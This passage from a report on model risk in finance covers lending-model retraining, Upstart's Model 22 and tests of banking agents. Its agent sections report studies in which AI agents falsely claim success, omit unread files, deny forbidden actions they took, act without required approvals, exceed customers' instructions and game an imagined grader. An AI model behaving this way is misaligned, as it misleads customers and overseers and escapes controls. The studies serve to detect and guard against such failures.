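A more serious problem for a lender is that the study treats every loan's outcome as known at the end of the year it was made. The model for 2015 was trained on loans made between 2012 and 2014, and borrowers would still have been repaying many of those at the time. A real lender would have had to retrain on older loans, or on early missed payments, and would probably have gained less from retraining.

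The rule has a flaw that better thresholds can't fix. Like the PSI, the drift score misses a rise in defaults among borrowers whose inputs stay the same, so the rule leaves the model unchanged even when outcomes show that its probabilities are far too low. It also retrains a model that is working well if the inputs have changed enough. A lender could keep the drift score as an early warning and update the model whenever a calibration gap is confirmed.

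The study covers one lender and one type of model, so it doesn't show how often other firms should retrain. Its results are still a reason for a lender to fit a new model every year, compare it with the current one on later loans, and replace the current one only if the gain is worth the disruption.

### Upstart's cautious quarter

Upstart, an American online lending marketplace, uses machine-learning models to assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions. More than 90% of its loans go through without any work by its staff. In May 2025 it launched a new version of its model, called Model 22, and promoted it as more accurate, according to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about lawsuits against company directors and officers.

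From July to September 2025, the share of Upstart's loan inquiries that became loans fell to 20.6%, from 23.9% in the previous quarter. Upstart explained that its model had detected signs of economic stress and therefore approved slightly fewer people, charged higher interest rates and sometimes offered smaller loans (*UPST Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025).

At the earlier rate, the quarter's inquiries would have produced about 69,000 more loans. That figure somewhat overstates the model's effect, because Upstart (2025) began to include home-loan inquiries in the calculation that quarter and its marketing had also reached people who were less likely to qualify. Upstart said the first change would have lowered earlier rates by less than half a percentage point. The number of loans still grew by 15%, because inquiries had risen by more than 30%. But the loans totaled $2.9 billion, less than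 the $3.3 billion analysts had expected, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025).

The main signal was a rise of almost 0.2 in the Upstart Macro Index, the company's estimate of how much the economy is raising defaults among otherwise similar borrowers. The index was in the 1.4s for most of 2025, so this rise implies about 14% more defaults. At the earlier lender, that would raise an applicant's default risk from 13% to nearly 15%, past the cut-off. Borrowers were also repaying early, which leaves less interest to cover defaults and led the model to set higher interest rates.

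Dave Girouard, then Upstart's chief executive, told investors that the system was behaving "exactly as it was designed", but also that it was "maybe overreacting". Both statements can be true, because a company can design a model that is too sensitive. Paul Gu, then the chief technology officer, attributed the tightening partly to real volatility in the economy and partly to the model's design and to sampling variance, the chance differences between Upstart's borrowers and the wider population. Upstart had built its models to respond as fast as possible to new repayment patterns, even within groups such as federal employees, and Gu acknowledged that this could make them too responsive.

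Gu said the model was ranking borrowers better than ever, so any problem lay in calibration. The company had already changed its calibration method, and Gu expected the change to cut unwanted monthly swings in the conversion rate by about half.

It is hard to tell whether the tightening was a mistake. The index soon fell back, but Upstart produces the index itself, so the fall isn't independent evidence. Gu conceded that with hindsight one could call the episode "a bit of a false negative", though Girouard would not go that far. American Banker reported that an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies found the explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market. Upstart pointed to strong repayment on its loans, but an overcautious model would produce that too. Better evidence would come from the borrowers the model only just approved. If far fewer of them default than it predicted, it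 was too cautious.

Girouard also told investors, "we don't overrule the model". That policy protects lenders from managers who would overrule it to get more volume, as investors accused Zillow of doing. But Gu's account of sampling error shows why the company still needs people who can question the model's calibration, with evidence and an independent review.

Upstart's shares opened 14.8% lower the next day. On 7 April 2026 a shareholder, Anthony Dunn, sued the company in a federal court in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026). The suit alleges that Model 22 frequently overreacted to bad economic signals, and that Upstart misled investors by overstating the model's accuracy and issuing unrealistic revenue forecasts. Berger Montague, a law firm that represents investors, lists the case as pending. An earlier suit,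 from 2022, alleged that Upstart had misled investors about the reliability of its model and the demand for its loans as the market weakened, according to Willkie (2023), a law firm that represented other defendants. A judge dismissed part of that suit in September 2023 and in March 2025 allowed investors to pursue it as a class, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse.

Later results don't settle whether the new calibration worked. Upstart (2026) reported a conversion rate of 19.4% for the last quarter of 2025, but it had changed the definition, so the figure isn't comparable with the earlier 20.6%. On the new definition, the rate was up from 18.0% a year earlier. The company had also released two more models by then. According to Upstart's *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), one was trained on data from people who had applied to Upstart but borrowed elsewhere.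 That should help with the missing outcomes of refused applicants.

Upstart's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 33.7% higher than a year before. But the company cut its full-year forecast from $1.4 billion to $1.35 billion, and Gu, by now chief executive, blamed economic pressure. Those figures, from FinancialContent's *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) posts better-than-expected sales in Q3 2026, stock soars* (2026), also depend on demand, marketing and funding. A direct test would run the old and new calibration methods on the same applicants each month and compare how much approvals swing.

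### Reacting too slowly or reacting to noise

Suppose a lender updates its estimate of the default rate every month using 1,000 newly finished loans. If the true rate is 10%, chance alone typically moves the monthly figure by 0.95 percentage points. The lender can smooth this out by moving its estimate only part of the way towards each new figure, but it will then be slower to notice a real change. The table shows what happens when the true rate jumps by four percentage points.

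| Weight on the newest month | Typical error from chance | Error left 3 months after the jump | Error left after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 points | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.55 points | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| 25% | 0.36 points | 1.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 10% | 0.22 points | 2.9 points | 2.1 points |

The last two columns leave out error from chance. The best weight for a lender depends on how often the true rate jumps and by how much. More data helps, because four times as many loans halve the error from chance at any weight. Gu did not explain how Upstart halved its measurement error. If it did so by averaging over a longer period, its model will also take longer to respond to a real downturn.

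Even a very large lender has little data on small groups. About 105,000 repayments fall due at Upstart each day, or roughly 3.15 million a month. Suppose borrowers miss 2% of them. Chance moves the monthly total of missed payments by about 0.4%, but in a group that makes up 0.5% of borrowers, it moves the group's total by about 5.6%. If the company watches 100 such groups, about five will appear to change by more than 11% in a given month by chance alone.

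A lender can therefore react quickly to changes across all its loans and more cautiously to changes in one group. A standard formula for the share of a group's apparent change to accept is

weight = real variance / (real variance + chance variance)

If the group's true rate typically moves by 3% a month and chance adds 5.6%, the weight is 9 / (9 + 31.4), or about 0.22. A 10% rise in missed payments should then raise the group's predicted risk by only about 2% until later months confirm the rise.

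Girouard argued that a model that overreacts is better than one that underreacts. The cost of defaults doesn't by itself support this. The lender in the earlier example has an expected profit of 10 − 70p dollars on a $100 loan, where p is the probability of default. If the model overstates risk by two points and the lender refuses someone whose true risk is 13.3%, it gives up an expected $0.69. If the model understates risk by two points and the lender approves someone whose true risk is 15.3%, it loses an expected $0.71. The two errors cost about the same because the approval cut-off already accounts for a default losing more than a repaid loan earns.

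Upstart's better argument is that banks and investors fund most of its loans and may stop if they lose money. A lender with little capital also has reason to fear losses more than missed profits. But a lender that overreacts may not find out, because refused applicants leave no repayment record. It can keep approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, to learn when to loosen its standards again.

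### After a failure

Suppose the lender discovers that a broken data transfer has set one in ten applicants' incomes to zero for three weeks. At 4,000 applications a day, that is 8,400 people, and the model has wrongly refused many of them.

The lender should first stop automatic decisions on any application that shows an income of zero. It can keep using the model for everyone else if it has checked that their data are sound. Before changing anything, staff should save the model, its settings, the inputs and the logs, because a hurried repair can destroy evidence or, as at Knight Capital, spread the fault.

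The affected applications then go to the fallback. The old model is not a suitable fallback if it uses incomes from the same broken transfer. The 20 underwriters in the earlier example can review 480 applications a day, so they could review these 400 and ask the applicants for proof of income.

Next, the lender has to find everyone the fault affected. It should date the fault from when zero incomes became more common, not from when somebody noticed. It can then restore the correct incomes, rerun every decision since that date and list those that change. This works only if the lender kept the original inputs and the model version and cut-off in force at the time. Equifax could recalculate its scores this way, but if a model has learned something wrong, a retrained model gives only a better estimate of the right output. In that case, people should review the decisions on which the old and new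 models disagree, starting with those where the customer had most to lose.

If the rerun turns 2,500 refusals into approvals, the lender should tell those applicants about the mistake and offer a new decision based on their current circumstances, since some will have borrowed elsewhere or lost a job. Other customers may be paying too high a rate. Someone charged 20% instead of 10% on the earlier three-year loan of $10,000 has overpaid by about $294 after six months, and the lender should refund that and lower the rate. If a fault led to loans that people can't afford, the lender can't simply demand the money back, but it can set aside reserves for the losses and offer easier terms before borrowers fall behind. It also needs to correct its records, or the next model will learn from the false zeros.

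Finally, the lender should add the failure to the tests that every future version must pass. The tests should cover zero incomes, missing incomes, monthly incomes recorded as yearly ones, and zeros in other fields. Testing only for zero incomes would repeat Knight's mistake of 2011, when it fixed one source of wrong orders and didn't look for others. Validators can withhold some of these cases from the developers. The lender should restart the repaired system on a small share of decisions and check the share of zero incomes every day.

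## Checking language-model agents that do financial work

Agents built on language models are harder to test than credit models, which take a fixed list of inputs and, once frozen, always return the same number for the same inputs. An agent's inputs are open-ended, because a customer can ask for a refund in any words, attach a contract or change the request halfway through. Its results also vary between runs of the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks five times with the models' randomness turned off where the supplier allowed it. The results still varied, and the researchers list rounding differences and the load on the supplier's servers among the possible causes.

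An agent with access to accounts can do harm before it produces any answer that a tester could score. The supplier can also change the underlying model after a test, so the system in use may not be the one that passed.

The language model is only part of what a firm runs. The program around it, called a harness, controls what text the model receives, which tools it can use, and whether anything checks an action before it happens.

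### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent resolves a disputed payment in ten steps and gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and any mistake spoils the result, the agent gets the right result about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

| Success on each step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

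To finish 95% of ten-step tasks, the agent needs to get about 99.5% of steps right.

The steps in a real task aren't independent. An agent that corrects half its mistakes effectively succeeds at 97.5% of steps and finishes 78% of tasks. Mistakes can also cluster. If the agent fails every step of one task in 20 and handles the rest perfectly, it finishes 95% of tasks. Clustered mistakes are better for a bank than scattered ones, because testing can reveal which tasks to keep away from the agent.

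### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed four dimensions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

**Consistency** is whether the agent gets the same result each time. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task scores (2p − 1)² on that task. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the researchers wanted a measure separate from accuracy. They also compared the actions the agent took and the computing resources it used in each run.

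**Robustness** is accuracy under disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The disturbances were tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when its instructions are reworded scores 0.75.

**Predictability** is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The overall measure is 1 minus the Brier score. A bank could use good confidence estimates to send doubtful cases to staff.

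**Safety** is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general tasks, such as web research, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks, even though accuracy rose a lot. Newer models were better calibrated and broke far fewer rules, but consistency barely improved. Most models handled broken tools well, but some did worse when the researchers merely reworded an instruction. Wrong charges and refunds were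 the most common violation in customer service.

The consistency measure may understate progress. An agent whose success rate on every task rises from 10% to 90% scores 0.64 before and after, and one whose rate rises only to 50% drops from 0.64 to zero. A bank would care more about the share of tasks an agent gets right every time.

A better model can make an agent much more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose computer faults, using a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol. Replacing Luna with Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once in three tries by only 2 to 7 points. But the share solved in some tries and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so the share solved in all three rose by more than 25 points.

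Models of similar ability can differ in consistency, which matters to a bank customer, who gets the result of one run rather than the average. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran each of its programming tasks five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%, but GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so on nine. A third model, Claude Fable 5.1, varied most from run to run on individual tasks, but its average score was the most stable because the variations cancelled out across tasks.

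### Bank employees' work

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tests language-model agents in two simulated banks with accounts, contracts, policies and e-mails. It has 50 tasks, such as settling a loan or reconciling returned goods. In 25 of them, the agent receives a single assignment. In the other 25, it works with a simulated manager who supplies information, handles approvals and changes instructions. Four models attempted each task eight times, for 1,600 attempts in total. An attempt passed only if it met every scored requirement.

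| Model | Passes on single assignments, out of 200 | Passes with Marcus, out of 200 | Tasks passed at least once, out of 50 | Tasks passed all eight times, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77 | 73 | 38 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84 | 88 | 35 | 8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 68 | 73 | 42 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 110 | 85 | 34 | 13 |

Grok passed the most tasks at least once, but it passed only one task on every attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol passed the most tasks on every attempt, even though it passed the fewest at least once.

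The failures cluster by task. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 55% of its attempts at single assignments. If every attempt had an independent 55% chance of passing, the model would pass all eight attempts on fewer than 1% of tasks, but it did so on eight of the 25. It is therefore useful for a bank to test an agent on the particular tasks it will do. Eight passes on a task are still weak evidence, because by the formula used earlier for fraud tests they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

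Many of the errors would be easy to miss. In one task, the agent had to credit a shop for two returned items and collect $344.20 in fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, across all four models, the agent credited amounts that already had the fees taken off and then charged the fees again. In another task, the agent had to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners, taking into account other assets they already held. Gemini paid one partner $165 too much and the other two too little in all eight attempts, and Grok did the same in seven. The payments still added up to $40,000, so checking the total would not have revealed the error.

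Agents also made the right decision without finishing the work. They got the main decision right in 574 attempts at single assignments, but left out required actions in 173 of those attempts (30%).

The approval failures are more worrying. In nine tasks that required approval, the agents carried out the transaction in 255 attempts and broke the approval rule in 41 of them. They acted without approval in 31, exceeded the approved amount in five, and paid $20.47 less than the approved amount in another five. Grok had no such failures. A bank can use separate software to refuse any payment that lacks a matching approval, rather than rely on the agent to follow the rule, but this would not have prevented the double fees.

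Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet do financial work unsupervised. The results support this for the tasks tested, but they don't establish which model is best. There were only 25 tasks of each type, so the uncertainty is large. GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 55%, for example, has a 95% interval of 39.5% to 70%. GPT-6.1 Sol graded all the attempts, including its own. Claude Opus 5.5 graded them separately, also including its own, and agreed on whether an attempt had passed in about 98% of cases. Keeping the tasks private stops suppliers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders without access from rerunning the test.

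### A satisfied investor and a faulty backtest

*FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by having them build and backtest a trading strategy for a simulated investor. The investor begins with a vague idea and reveals the details only when the agent asks. The agent has to find its own data and use nothing dated after a set cutoff. Programs then check the dates, recalculate the returns from the agent's list of trades, and help compare the strategy with the one the investor wanted. The researchers accepted a session only if the investor was satisfied and none of 15 checks failed.

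Four agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, attempted ten tasks three times each. So did Claude Opus 5.5 without any tools. None of the 150 sessions passed. The investor was satisfied in 35, and every one of those failed at least one check:

- 29 came without a trade list or prices, so nobody could recalculate the returns.
- 15 used data from after the cutoff or made trades before the signal for them.
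- 15 delivered a different strategy from the one the investor wanted.

Some sessions had more than one of these faults. In one, the investor wanted to bet that recent price moves would reverse, but the agent bet that they would continue. The report gave the largest loss from a peak as 18.96%, but the agent's data showed 21.91%, above the investor's 20% limit.

A language model grading these 35 sessions would have accepted 17 of them. It agreed well with human experts on the four checks it handled, but those checks didn't include recalculating the returns.

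The result of zero out of 150 depends partly on the rules. Two strict completeness checks failed in nearly every session, but without them only two sessions would have passed. The time limit may matter more, because 70% of the agents' turns hit the five-minute maximum. But time doesn't explain why agents raised only 54% to 64% of the details that the investor had not volunteered. A firm could require the agent to write out the full strategy and get it approved before running any backtest.

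The researchers also let an agent with a memory practise each task, with feedback after every session. It passed all ten, after a median of 34.5 sessions per task. This shows that the tasks are possible, but not that the agent became reliable, because it stopped practising each task once it had passed. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback could have leaked information about the hidden strategy.

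### Conduct rules and date arithmetic

Banks also have rules about how staff treat customers, such as checking identity before discussing an account. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested whether four open-weight models, which a bank can download and run itself, followed such rules. Each model handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 conversations. A program scored the actions and messages without using a language model as a judge.

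The models handled between 87.3% and 92.1% of cases correctly, depending on the harness. The errors clustered in two of the 11 groups of rules, both of which involve counting days or months. The models got 67% to 71% of cases right when customers had 14 days to cancel a loan, and 60% to 88% when customers had 13 months to claim a refund for an unauthorised payment.

In the test, the date was always 26 October 2026, and the 14 days started on the day after signing. A customer who signed on 12 October could still cancel, but one who signed on 11 October could not. Ordinary code gets this right every time, so a bank should let code calculate the deadline and block late cancellations. A stronger language model might also get it right. The four models tested were of moderate size, and Huyut had switched off their reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering.

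In one harness, a second copy of the same model reviewed every message and account change before it went ahead. Violations fell from 9.6% of cases to 6.4%, and the agents didn't refuse legitimate requests any more often. But the reviewer made no difference in loan-cancellation cases, probably because it also miscounted the days. A check by the same model is therefore worth having, but it can make the same mistakes as the agent.

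The harness mattered much more for some models than for others. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly with the reviewer, but 82.1% when it had to search for the relevant policy instead of being given the whole manual. Another stayed between 87.8% and 89.7% in every harness. The evidence that models differ in this way falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Testing the model and harness together is still sensible, because the bank will use them together.

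Checking only the final result can miss broken rules. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking and five other regulated sectors. Agents reached the right result in 69% of 840 runs, but broke a required process in 80% of those runs. For example, an agent might file a disputed payment correctly without telling the customer that the bank also needs written confirmation. The standard was strict, since one missed requirement failed the run. Breaking the test's rules also doesn't necessarily mean breaking the law.

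### False reports of success

An agent can fail at a task and then tell the customer that it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, June 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from eight families of models. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures (36%), or about 6% of all conversations, the final message wrongly reported success. The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for one of the Qwen models, even though it reasons before it answers.

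The share also varied by setting, from at least 45% of failures in airline and retail service to 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check whether the repair had worked. A customer's ability to check may discourage false reports, but the study had only one such setting, so something else about telecoms could explain the difference.

Asking another language model to find the false reports of success worked poorly. Across five models and several sets of instructions, the best AUC for separating false successes from real ones was below 0.65. A simple classifier based on the words in the conversation reached 0.83. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best language model caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. The classifier also did much worse when Advani trained it on airline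 conversations and used it on retail ones, or the reverse, so a bank would need to train it on its own examples.

Newer agents similarly often fail to disclose that a review is incomplete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs (about 55% of all runs), they either reported a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely reported a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had read everything. These were programming agents, but a bank that asks an agent to check 40 loan files faces the same risk.

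In the test of conduct rules, 287 conversations included a violation. In 26% of these, the agent took a forbidden action and then told the customer that it had not. Typically, it cancelled a loan after the deadline and then told the customer that the deadline had passed. Huyut treats the 26% as approximate, because the customer's scripted reply assumed a refusal and may have prompted the denial. Agents almost never reported an action they had not taken, perhaps because the simulated bank's tools for changing accounts always worked.

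Anyone reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The remedy for both errors is to compare what the agent reports with what happened in the account. If the agent writes that it refunded $245, a program can look for a $245 credit. For a file review, the program can compare the list of files with the log of those the agent opened. The agent may open a file and still review it poorly, so staff also need to check a sample of the work.

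### From simulated tasks to real use

None of these finance tests compares an agent's simulated results with its later record at a real bank. They are good at revealing kinds of failure, such as paying before approval, but a bank can't use them to predict how often each will occur among its own customers.

One weakness of these tests is that they rely on simulated people. Earlier research that Cao and colleagues cite found that agents' success rates change with the model playing the user, and that no language model faithfully reproduces individual investors' decisions. In their own test, two experts reviewed 60 failed sessions, found a serious error by the simulated investor in only three, and blamed the agent for 53. In Rupawalla's test, the agent once divided money without asking the simulated customer, Marcus, who accepted the result and told it to leave things as they were. That attempt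 was still graded as a failure, but a simulated customer that gives in too easily can hide problems that an annoyed customer would raise.

Agents may also respond to signs that they are being tested. While developing the tasks, Rupawalla found an attempt in which Gemini split a $204 refund into two payments, reasoning that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions". The customer lost nothing, but the agent had acted on a grading rule it had imagined. An agent that responds to grading in this way may behave differently in live work.

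The error rate in real use could be higher or lower than in these tests. Real records are messier, and rare requests are more varied than 50 tasks can cover. But a bank can give an agent more time, narrower tasks, better tools and staff who know the customer. The error rate also depends on the share of requests that are difficult. If an agent fails 2% of routine requests and 40% of difficult ones, it would fail 21% of requests in a test with equal numbers of each, but 3.9% at a branch where 95% of requests are routine.

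Newer models may also do better than the ones tested, but the programming results are a reason not to assume they are more consistent. A bank should rerun its own test cases whenever the model changes, then give the agent a shadow run, in which it proposes actions on real requests but can't carry them out. This won't show how the agent handles the consequences of its actions.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

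A test result applies to one model, in one harness, doing particular tasks. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a standard document for recording those conditions, partly in response to US guidance on model risk that leaves out agents. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks.

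Each profile makes a claim that a test could prove wrong: this agent works reliably within stated limits. The limits have four axes:

- **Autonomy:** how much the agent does without a person.
- **Operational design domain:** where it works, including the type of task, data, customers and country.
- **Action class:** what it may and may not do. There are 12 classes, ranging from reading records to moving money and creating other agents.
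- **Control envelope:** what contains it, such as approvals, spending caps, restricted passwords and logs.

The autonomy axis has five tiers and a label for agents whose limits nobody has specified:

| Tier | What the agent does | What happens if it can't continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, but takes no action | A person is already doing the task |
| T1 | Takes single actions when a person asks | The person takes over |
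| T2 | Carries out several steps, with a person approving each important action | The person takes over |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure | A person takes over after a handoff |
| T4 | Acts without approval inside limits that software enforces | The system moves to a tested safe state |
| U | Unspecified | Unspecified |

An agent's tier depends on what people do in practice. If a bank's staff approve every proposal within two seconds and never change or reject one, the agent belongs in T3 even if the bank's policy calls it T2. This is a sensible response to automation bias, but nobody has yet established how fast or uncritical approvals must be before they no longer count as human review.

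The proposal includes the example of an agent that investigates possible money laundering. It may read customer data, draft a report and recommend what to do, but it can't close the case, freeze an account or contact the customer. An analyst approves each decision. The claim lasts one month, or until something important changes.

Several changes would normally void a profile:

- using the agent for a new type of task or customer;
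- giving it more consequential actions or new access;
- removing an important control;
- changing how several agents pass work to one another;
- changing the model or harness in a way that could alter tested behaviour.

A firm can support its claim at three levels: by compiling its own documents, by running its own tests on the agent, or by having a qualified outsider run the tests. The overall level is the lowest level reached on any of the four axes, so an independent test of a bank's spending caps can't make up for an untested approval process. Some requirements are absolute, and failing one blocks the profile however good the agent's average result is.

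Such a profile is a better basis for a decision than a single benchmark score, because results in the finance tests depended so much on the task and, for some models, on the harness. But its value depends on the quality of the tests behind it. Agents in the trading-strategy test cost between $0.80 and $2.24 per session, so the 3,000 failure-free runs needed to support a failure rate below 0.1% would cost roughly $2,400 to $6,700. That would be affordable every month, but writing 3,000 realistic and different cases and working out the correct result for each would cost more. Running 50 cases 60 times each would reveal inconsistency, but little about how the agent handles unusual requests.

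The September paper is a working draft, and its next step is to compile profiles for agents in real use. It has not yet shown that two banks would describe the same agent in the same way, that the results justify the cost, or that a good profile predicts fewer incidents. An agent can also change between tests. A new model version should void the profile, but the bank may keep relying on it if the supplier doesn't announce the change and the bank's daily test cases don't detect it.

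### Customers' agents inside bank accounts

Recent incidents at American banks involved customers' own AI agents. EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026) describes an October 2026 Axios report that agents had reached accounts at major banks. Customers had generally given the agents access and their login details, but some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reported that some had attempted transactions that violated policy. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* also reported that banks had detected the activity.

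The following month, major banks were warning customers that they could be liable for their agents' mistakes (Michelle, 2026, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*). Rabanser and colleagues cite reports of an earlier mistake, in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made an unauthorised purchase without getting the required confirmation from the user.

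These incidents affect the banks' other models, though they don't measure how reliable the banks' own agents are. A fraud model trained on people's behaviour may have no examples of a customer's agent logging in at 3 a.m. and paying 12 bills in a minute, so it may block payments the customer asked for. If the bank retrains the model to accept such behaviour, it may also let through payments by a thief who uses an agent and a stolen password. Login details alone won't distinguish the thief from the customer, so the bank needs a way for customers to register an agent and limit what it can spend.

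## Failures shared by many firms

The checks described so far apply to one firm's model at a time, so they can't measure how likely many firms' models are to fail together.

If ten lenders each use a model with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten models fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. If every failure instead comes from one component that all ten models share, such as a data feed, the chance is 1%.

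| Cause of failures | At least one lender fails | All ten fail | Average failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lender's own faults | 9.6% | practically zero | 0.1 |
| Half own faults, half a shared component | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| A shared component only | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.1 |

A supervisor who examined each lender separately would find the same 1% in every row. Sharing also makes trouble rarer, so the arrangement can look safe for decades. But if all ten lenders stop lending at once, customers cannot switch to another lender, as they could if only one had stopped.

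### How sound models fail together

Shared data can cause models at many firms to fail at the same time. The Equifax fault affected many lenders at once, however carefully each had tested its own model. A shared supplier creates a similar risk, because an outage at one cloud company can stop the fraud models of every bank that runs them there.

Firms can also make the same mistake without sharing any component. Ten lenders that train their models on loans made during the same boom may all misjudge the same type of loan.

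Trading firms are also exposed to each other's sales, which lower the prices of what they hold. A firm can lose money even if its model values a share correctly, because someone else has to sell.

### The losses of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative hedge funds, which pick shares using statistical rules, had record losses. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) cites newspaper reports that one Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week and that a Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", a remark that Khandani and Lo quoted in an earlier paper. If returns followed a bell curve, nobody would expect even one such move in the lifetime of the universe, so the risk estimates behind the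 remark must have been badly wrong.

The funds bought shares they ranked highly and sold short (borrowed and sold) an equal amount of shares they ranked poorly, so that gains and losses from general market moves would roughly cancel out. Most of these strategies were simpler than today's learned models. Typical rankings used measures anyone could calculate in a spreadsheet, such as a company's book value relative to its share price, or how much its share price had risen over the past year.

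Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they reconstructed events from public data. They ranked about 1,400 American stocks each month on five well-known measures and simulated a portfolio for each measure, buying the top tenth and shorting the bottom tenth. If funds were closing such portfolios, stocks near the top or bottom of the rankings should have traded unusually heavily, and they did. In early August, the rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading activity between stocks, but they had never explained more than 5% before July.

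The researchers also used about 805 million trades to simulate a simple form of market-making, the business of standing ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers. Every five minutes, the strategy bought the stocks that had just fallen most and shorted those that had just risen most. In the two weeks before 6 August, it earned between 0.04% and 0.07% per five-minute trade on an average day, because most small price moves reverse. It loses when prices keep moving the same way, as they do when a large seller keeps selling. Khandani and Lo inferred this sequence:

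- **1 August:** a short burst of selling from 10:45 to 11:30 in the morning.
- **6 August:** heavier selling from the opening until about 1 p.m. The market-making strategy lost money over the whole day for the first time in the sample.
- **8 August:** losses in every group of stocks they examined, averaging 0.19% per five-minute trade. They suspect that hedge funds acting as market-makers, which had no duty to stay, had withdrawn.
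- **10 August:** a sharp rebound that erased nearly all of that week's losses in the five simulated portfolios.

Borrowing turned modest price moves into large losses. A fund with 8:1 leverage holds $4 of shares and is short another $4 for every $1 of its own money. With that leverage, the book-value portfolio would have lost 24% between the morning of 1 August and the close on 7 August, and the portfolio based on past price rises would have lost 31% on 8 and 9 August.

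A loss at one fund can spread to others with the same positions. For example, a fund with $100 million of capital holds $400 million of shares and is short $400 million of others. If the shares it holds fall by 3% and those it is short rise by 3%, the fund loses $24 million and has $76 million left. To return to its original 8:1 ratio of positions to capital, it must cut its positions from $800 million to $608 million. These $192 million of trades push prices further against any other fund with the same positions. If prices then recover completely, the fund regains only about $18 million, because its positions are now smaller.

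Khandani and Lo call their conclusions "indirect, tentative, and speculative". They can't identify who sold first or why. A firm with losses on subprime mortgages may have needed cash, or several managers may have decided separately to reduce their borrowing. Khandani and Lo simulated only simple strategies in American stocks. The slow decline of some portfolios in July could also have come from an ordinary change in what investors wanted. The rebound is better evidence of forced selling, since price falls caused by bad news about hundreds of companies would not normally reverse within days.

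If this explanation is right, the danger depended mainly on how many other funds held the same shares with borrowed money, rather than on the funds' rankings. A backtest would have missed that danger even with a perfect correction for overfitting.

### Do language-model traders follow the crowd?

Herding means ignoring one's own information to copy other traders. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) tested whether language models herd. They repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals, but replaced the professionals with four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader sees the past trades and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, then buys, sells or does nothing.

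| Share of decisions | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the private signal, basic version | 45.7% | 61.0% |
| Herded, basic version | 4.9% | 0% |
| Followed the private signal, uncertain version | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Herded, uncertain version | 6.2% | 0% |

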